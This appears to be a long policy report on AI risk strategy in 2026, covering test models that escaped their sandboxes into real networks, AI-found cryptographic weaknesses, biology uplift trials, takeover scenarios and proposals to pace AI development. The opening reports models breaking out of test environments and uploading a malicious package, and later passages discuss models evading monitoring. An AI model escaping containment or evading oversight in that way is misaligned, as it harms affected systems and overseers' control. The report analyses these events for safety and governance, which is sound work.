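The clearest evidence that AI can break into real networks by itself comes from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, although OpenAI had not intended it (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). According to Booz Allen, a model found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and entered Hugging Face's working network. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner.

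Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains that testers had told Anthropic's models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had recklessly pursued their tasks and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

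These cases counter part of CSIS's argument, because the targets were real systems and no person chose the route. They are weak evidence of how often a criminal would succeed, because the models were among the strongest in the world and had large computing budgets. A leader planning a decisive act would have to test its AI's ability to attack before relying on it, and in 2026 four of the leading developers failed to keep such tests contained. A rival that found the model in its network would learn what the leader could do.

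Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems like GLM-5.2, which helped the company respond, could fend off millions more attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes the researcher Henry Papadatos calling this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI engineers, so its success is better evidence that these systems can protect similar companies than that they can protect everyone.

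### Cryptography

Encryption is a good test of whether defenders can act before attackers, because a mathematical weakness can affect millions of systems at once and replacing an algorithm takes years. Two cases from 2026 differ mainly in how many people already used the algorithm.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to resist future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

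Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so anyone can check it by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A second result, on a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher, needed more expert attention to verify. Neither result affected any system in use.

Defenders using an AI model were the first to find the weakness in HAWK, before banks and governments had installed the algorithm. The response cost almost nothing because nobody had to replace anything. Without AI, the weakness might have stayed hidden until the algorithm was in use. An attacker with the same model could have kept the discovery secret until then.

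On December 5, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid. The Financial Times reported that the discovery did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

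Replacements already exist, because the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers don't have these weaknesses. In the earlier inequality, *b* is therefore close to zero, and the outcome depends on whether the adoption lag *A* is shorter than the diffusion lag *D*. Both companies have brought forward their own switch to the new standards, to the first half of 2027.

Suppose open-weight models could find the same weaknesses four to seven months after the announcement, AISI's range for hacking skills. The knowledge would then spread between early April and early July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew first and have unusually good engineers, would finish at about the same time. Most hospitals, factories and small companies would finish much later.

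The real diffusion lag could be longer, because open-weight models have trailed further in hard mathematics than in most skills, and an attacker who knows about a weakness may still need an enormous amount of computing to exploit it. It could also be shorter, because two companies found the weaknesses independently and held them for some time before disclosing them, and every other laboratory now knows there are weaknesses to find. The governments that were told first also run intelligence services, which may use the information for their own purposes.

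Switching also can't protect messages that have already been recorded. Anyone who recorded encrypted messages in 2026 can read them if they later learn how to break the old algorithm. The companies' handling of the discovery gave defenders the best start they could reasonably expect. Whether it was enough will depend on whether people who run old equipment and have not yet heard of the discovery make the switch.

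### Biology

Nobody has run a program like Glasswing in biology, and the best evidence comes from small trials of how much AI helps beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, they attempted tasks resembling the steps of producing a virus. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

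The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of 0.7 to 2.6 is compatible with anything from a small hindrance to a large benefit. The trial therefore rules out that a mid-2025 chatbot turned most beginners into competent virologists, but it can't rule out meaningful help. It also provides little evidence about people with some training, who might get more out of the advice, or about the much stronger models of late 2026.

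Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. These safeguards work better on closed models than on open-weight ones. Of the 375 specialized biological AI tools covered in the report, only 3% had any safeguards.

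Defenders have gained tools as well. Bogaart and colleagues note that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But they use language models widely for reviewing literature, writing and coding. This can shorten the start of a vaccine project without shortening clinical trials or manufacturing. A biological equivalent of Mythos would give defenders a few months' warning, but they may need years.

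## Which combinations favor an act, a process or neither

If each of the three conditions has only two values, there are eight cases. A lead is long if it lasts long enough to complete every step of a decisive act. In the earlier worked example, the steps that AI couldn't speed up took six and a half months, and a careful group may need more than a year. A takeoff is fast if one year brings three or more years of progress at the pace of the early 2020s. Attack has the advantage if at least one route to a global catastrophe costs far less to use than to block. Defense has the advantage if people can afford protection against every such route, although they still have to install it.

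| Lead | Takeoff | Advantage | Decisive act | Gradual process | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Fast | Attack | Feasible | Not viable | Process: weak defenses, and no time to agree on restrictions |
| Long | Fast | Defense | Possible, but harder | Viable if the leader shares its defenses early | Process, if people install defenses too slowly |
| Long | Slow | Attack | Possible only against narrow targets | Viable only by restricting dangerous AI | Act: small capability gap. Process: protection by itself |
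| Long | Slow | Defense | Only with a lead of several years | Viable | Act: small gap against strong defenses |
| Short | Fast | Attack | Not feasible | Not viable | Both: too little time, and weak defenses |
| Short | Fast | Defense | Not feasible | Doubtful | Act: too little time. Process: slow installation |
| Short | Slow | Attack | Not feasible | Viable only by restricting dangerous AI | Act: too little time and a small gap. Process: protection by itself |
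| Short | Slow | Defense | Not feasible | Viable | Act: too little time and a small gap |

A short lead rules out an act whatever the takeoff speed, because the slow steps take just as long in a fast takeoff. Protection is enough for a process only if takeoff is slow and defense has the advantage. If takeoff is slow but attack has the advantage, the process also has to control who can build or obtain dangerous AI, but governments may have years to negotiate how.

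The combination that most favors an act is also one in which a process fails, which explains much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Critch. Yudkowsky expects offense to beat defense and outsiders to respond too late, while Critch expects outsiders to regulate in time. Each one's recommendation roughly matches the table's entry for the world he expects.

### When both routes fail

The hardest case is a short lead and a fast takeoff when attack has the advantage over defense. Suppose the leader is three months ahead, and the slow steps of an act take six and a half months. A follower will have a dangerous AI three and a half months before the act is complete. The leader could look for a plan that needs only software, but it would have less than three months to make its AI trustworthy, while the AI was changing faster than ever. The leader would be under more pressure to try such a plan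 than in any other case, even though it would have the least reason to trust the AI that wrote it.

A gradual process does no better, because legislators would have a few months to pass laws that normally take years. Treaty negotiators would have even less time, since they first need something to agree on. If the danger is an engineered disease, there may be no defense that people could install in time. If it is a new kind of computer attack, the next one may arrive before most computer owners have dealt with the last.

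The remaining option is to slow progress down. If a dangerous ability would otherwise spread in three months and defenders need a year, developers have to cut the pace to a quarter of its present rate. This wouldn't make protection any cheaper, so attackers would still have the advantage. The result would be a slow takeoff with a short lead, where a process can work only while it keeps dangerous AI restricted. The restrictions would have to last until someone found cheaper defenses or until every developer used a reliable way to make AI safe.

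### How the three conditions affect one another

The table treats the conditions as independent, but a change in one usually changes the others. As with Kokotajlo's two cars, the effect of speed depends on who makes the discoveries that produce it. Suppose a follower is three months behind when progress speeds up. Each developer might have to make every discovery itself, or all the extra discoveries might be public.

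| Pace | Gap, private discoveries | Time to catch up, private discoveries | Gap, public discoveries | Time to catch up, public discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3 months of progress | 3 months | 3 months of progress | 3 months |
| 3× | 9 months of progress | 3 months | 3 months of progress | 1 month |
| 9× | 27 months of progress | 3 months | 3 months of progress | 10 days |

A fast takeoff hurts a process because it leaves defenders worse off whether discoveries are public or private. If the discoveries are public, defenders have less time to respond to each new ability. If they are private, defenders still have three months, but new abilities arrive three or nine times as often. At three times the pace, the slowest owners in the earlier patching example would have about fifteen batches of unfixed flaws whenever the newest ability spread, up from about five. A fast takeoff helps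 an act only if the leader's discoveries are private, because otherwise the leader's capability gap doesn't grow.

An advantage for attack also tends to shorten leads, because a follower that can break into the leader's network can steal a model instead of building one. A long lead can help defenders. Project Glasswing gave software companies several months to fix flaws using a model that attackers didn't have. But a leader planning an act can't easily use its lead to help defenders too, because sharing its best model with them would show rivals what the model can do and might let those rivals train on its outputs.

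### Strategies and the conditions they suit

Five well-known strategies each suit some of the eight cases.

| Strategy | Conditions it suits | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral act | Long lead, fast takeoff, attack has the advantage | The leader knows how long its lead is and can trust its AI |
| Spending a lead on safety | Long lead, at either speed | No rival overtakes the leader while it works |
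| Deterrence by threatened sabotage | Short lead, slow takeoff, attack has the advantage | States can recognize a bid for dominance in time |
| Defensive acceleration | Slow takeoff, with a balance that new technology can shift | Defensive technology arrives and spreads before the attacks |
| Resilience and institutional reform | Slow takeoff, defense has the advantage | Harm grows slowly enough for institutions to adapt |

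A leader can't be sure that its situation favors a unilateral act. Estimates of its lead can differ by months depending on the test, and the offense–defense balance is even less certain. If the leader is wrong about either, it may attack its rivals without stopping them.

Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D* describes a more peaceful option, in which the leader uses its lead to make AIs trustworthy enough to take over the safety work. Because the leader attacks nobody, it doesn't have to build equipment or survive retaliation, and even a few months can be useful. Anthropic has begun to do something like this on a small scale. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company is moving over 100 staff to safety work, and that Amodei called the six-week delay to its next model "very substantial".

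Six weeks is substantial compared with the gaps between American companies, and this leads to the best objection to the strategy. A company that is three weeks ahead and pauses for six ends up three weeks behind, and the company that overtakes it may be less careful. Even if the leader keeps its position and makes its own AI safe, the follower's AI will still arrive. Someone then has to defend against it or restrict it, so using the lead well doesn't by itself end the acute risk period.

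Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should deter one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that sees a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centers, which are easy to find and hard to protect. If every state expects this response, none should make the attempt. The arrangement requires no treaty and little trust.

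The weakness of deterrence is that states have to recognize the attempt. A software intelligence explosion could happen on chips that are already running, and the data center would look much the same from outside. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate the company's speedup, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. A state might miss the real attempt or bomb an ordinary data center by mistake. Deterrence also doesn't work on an AI that has escaped its developer, or on a terrorist with an open-weight model.

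Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). It means speeding up technologies that favor defense, such as air filtration, rapid vaccine development and software that is secure by design, preferably without giving any central authority more power. The aim is to shift the offense–defense balance rather than choose a strategy to suit it. The proposal is appealing because it threatens nobody and much of the work would be worth doing even if AI progress stalled.

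The best objection to defensive acceleration is that defenses may arrive too late. A city may need years to install air-cleaning equipment, and a fast takeoff could bring engineered diseases within months. Buterin, the person best known for defensive acceleration, also wants a way to slow AI down if defense falls behind. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their continued use every week.

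Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for resilience and institutional reform in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but say that how fast AI affects the world will depend mostly on changes in people and organizations. They call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence.

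Hospitals and governments will probably adopt AI slowly. But attackers don't need them to adopt it, and slow organizations are easier to attack. An AI company can also automate its own research without waiting for the rest of society. Resilience may be enough if that research doesn't produce an AI that can do catastrophic harm with little help from outside institutions. If it does, the slowness of those institutions won't prevent the harm and will mainly delay the response.

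### What slowing down can change

Those strategies mostly take the speed of AI progress as given, whereas pacing is an attempt to control it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating the date at which developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level.

If everyone halves their speed, a follower that was six months behind takes twelve months to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap stays the same, and defenders have twice as long to respond to each new ability. If only the leader halves its speed, the follower catches up after a year. By then the leader has made six months' worth of progress instead of twelve, so it has gained six months for safety work.

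A leader that slows down alone can delay the first dangerous AI by no more than its lead, because the follower will reach a dangerous level on its own schedule. This limit doesn't apply if the follower depends on copying the leader, because it then has to slow down too.

Amodei hopes that pacing could provide an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. The American lead over China has been about four to eight months, so the United States could not gain a year by itself unless its lead grew or Chinese developers also slowed. They might slow somewhat without an agreement, since they seem to learn from American models and research, but nobody knows how much. Amodei wants both to talk to China about safety and to keep export controls on chips, which might lengthen the lead. These aims may conflict, because China has less reason to accept limits that preserve an American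 advantage.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei doesn't want to stop training new models. He argued in September that the pauses proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behavior from the weak models of that time. Current models show such behavior, so researchers could use extra time to study it.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting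 for its rivals.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself.

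The waiting period limits how often the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion can run. If each model has to wait 90 days before it can help build its successor, the loop can run at most about four times a year, however capable the models become. With a 14-day wait, it could run about 26 times. Companies currently take months to build a new generation, so a 14-day wait would matter much only if those cycles became very short.

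Anthropic may have chosen 14 days because a company can wait that long alone and keep its lead, even when rivals are only weeks behind. It could lose the lead by waiting 90 days, which is a good reason to ask for a law that applies to everyone. A company could weaken either waiting period by releasing many small updates internally and arguing that none of them is a new frontier model. It could also keep using its previous model for research during the wait, so progress wouldn't stop.

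Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. A limit that applies equally to all companies can still benefit the leader by making it harder to catch. Amodei's request for legislation answers part of this objection, since Congress would write the rules and others would enforce them. His proposal would be more convincing if the people setting the limits had no stake in which company leads.

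Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead that Amodei claims without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Pacing is enough only if developers can solve the safety problems in the time it provides. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

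### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki has proposed, as Kaplan describes it, that developers agree on a series of "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. No developer would cross the next limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. This would tie the pace of AI progress to safety research and let developers with better monitoring move sooner, whereas a fixed waiting period ends even if that research has not advanced.

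An inspector could measure loss quickly, without having to judge whether a model's answers were useful. Comparing companies is harder, because the loss also depends on the training data and on how text is split into tokens. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would correct for differences in tokens but not in training data. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that comparing each company's models with its own earlier ones would be enough at first.

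Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposed AI speed limit but listed three drawbacks, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

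Kaplan also worries that a company could, with almost no downside for itself, deliberately change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica reports a related concern that companies held back by a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

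Kaplan would therefore combine Amodei's waiting period with three added measurements: the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together these would be harder to game than loss, but harder to measure. A model that recognizes a test of its ability to evade monitoring may perform worse on it, and estimates of the research speedup have wide margins of error. Kaplan's measurements cover more of what matters than Pachocki's single number, but they are less precise and leave more room for argument.

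A rule that covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could miss many of the models it was meant to slow, even though training compute might look like a simpler measure. California's SB 53 uses that threshold to decide which models count as frontier models. Kaplan revealed that Anthropic used fewer operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

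### Auditing where the chips go

Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, and inspectors could limit a company's total research compute without setting a threshold for each model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how. Each company logs every job its chips run, along with who started it and what data it used. It then sorts the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, safety work and research that improves capabilities. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

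In one of their examples, a company uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities without pacing, and 20% under a pacing rule. They accept that the basic version of this audit would fail if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%. That is 30% more than it reported, but still far less than the 66% it would use without pacing.

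The sorting is difficult because the same experiment can make a model safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let useful capabilities research go uncounted. They prefer a narrower rule than the simplest one, which would count everything a company does, because they think companies should be able to use their remaining chips to improve safety and serve customers.

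Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing similar figures on compute, as well as measures of how much AI research AI does by itself and how well people oversee AI agents. Embedded evaluators would monitor these numbers. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest a limit to what the public would learn. Inspectors can certify that a company is obeying a rule without publishing its secrets, but its rivals then have to trust the inspectors. That may be manageable between American companies, but it will be much harder between the United States and China, because each side may suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

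### The White House accord and Plan A

The widest agreement so far among American companies does little to slow them. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

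The accord could still help later, because limiting pace requires auditors and the companies have now agreed to have them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government is considering giving the accord legal force. No Chinese company signed it, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump rejected cooperation with China despite progress at a summit with President Xi. The US and Chinese governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

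Plan A, a detailed scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes what the project thinks should happen, not what it predicts. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, until 2040. This would give safety researchers far more time than any company or country could get by using up its own lead.

A delay that long can't depend only on watching large data centers. The compute needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year, according to an estimate mentioned earlier. If that continued for ten years, the same performance would need about 1/59,000 of the compute, and a job that once took 100,000 chips would take two. Progress in algorithms would probably slow if governments restricted large experiments, but even a much slower rate would eventually bring dangerous AI within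 reach of a project small enough to hide. The agreement therefore also has to restrict some research on algorithms, which inspectors can't monitor by counting, as they can with chips.

Plan A also needs governments to act early. The AI Futures Project has shortened its forecasts since it wrote the scenario, so there may be much less time to negotiate than the original date of 2030 implied. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation might come before an international agreement, the reverse of the order in the scenario. Starting at home would let the United States test its audits on its own companies, but it would also use up some of the American lead during talks with China.

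| Proposal | Who has to take part | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | All American frontier developers, and later China | Which models employees and AI agents use for research |
| Pachocki's limits on loss | All frontier developers | The loss of unreleased models on text they haven't seen, and each developer's progress in monitoring |
| Kaplan's wider set of measurements | All frontier developers | Finished models' abilities, attempts to evade monitoring, and AI's contribution to research |
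| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Whether companies carry out the controls and audits they promised |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The United States, China and anyone else with many advanced chips | Where chips are, what they run, and whether anyone is doing forbidden research on algorithms |

### Where late 2026 fits

Late 2026 most resembles the case in which the lead is short, takeoff is slow and offense has the advantage. No American company appears to be far enough ahead of the others to carry out a decisive act, and the United States' lead over China is shorter than a careful act would need. Progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, which is below this report's threshold for a fast takeoff. Defenders are doing well where software updates automatically but badly where it does not, and protection against engineered diseases would take years to build.

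Speed is the least certain part of this classification. If AI fully automates AI research in 2027, as several forecasters now expect, three years of progress could happen in one, which would be the hardest case. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He may be wrong, but a government that waited to find out would have no time left to prepare.

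On this reading, an act isn't feasible and protection alone isn't enough, so the best available strategy is a process that restricts or slows the most dangerous development. Work on defenses and resilience should continue during this process, because that work makes the restrictions less critical and would help in almost every case.

### Changing one condition at a time

A company whose lead grew from a few weeks to three months could spend more time on safety but still couldn't carry out an act. If the American lead over China grew to 18 months and the government could direct all the leading companies, the United States could slow down alone for most of the year or two that Amodei wants. At the present pace, 18 months would also bring about as much progress as three years did earlier, so some officials might start to consider an act. But China would still have nuclear weapons, and the United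 States could use its lead peacefully instead, which makes an act harder to justify.

If the United States lost its lead, it could no longer use that lead to make time for safety work, and slowing down unilaterally would gain nothing. An agreement might become easier to reach, though, because neither side would be giving up an advantage. The choice of strategy would then depend even more on whether the two governments could verify each other's promises.

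If instead the lead and the pace stayed the same but defense gained the advantage, cities would have affordable ways to stop epidemics, and owners of old equipment could afford to replace it. Restrictions would only have to last until people had installed these defenses, and governments could put most of their effort into paying for the installation. The strategy would change from controlling AI to preparing for it, as Buterin and Kapoor et al. recommend. But better software security alone wouldn't be enough while a cheap biological attack remained possible.

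A change in the pace of AI progress could alter the choice soonest. At the pace of the early 2020s, governments would have longer to negotiate, and defensive acceleration would have a better chance of working before the most dangerous abilities spread. At nine times that pace, a plan to improve the air in every city would come too late for the next year's dangers, and a leader three months ahead would still lack the time for a decisive act. Only slowing down would have much chance of working, but it would also be harder to arrange, since each month of delay in the negotiations would bring nine months of progress at the earlier pace. If governments and companies agreed on pacing rules while progress was still comparatively slow, they would have rules to enforce if it sped up.
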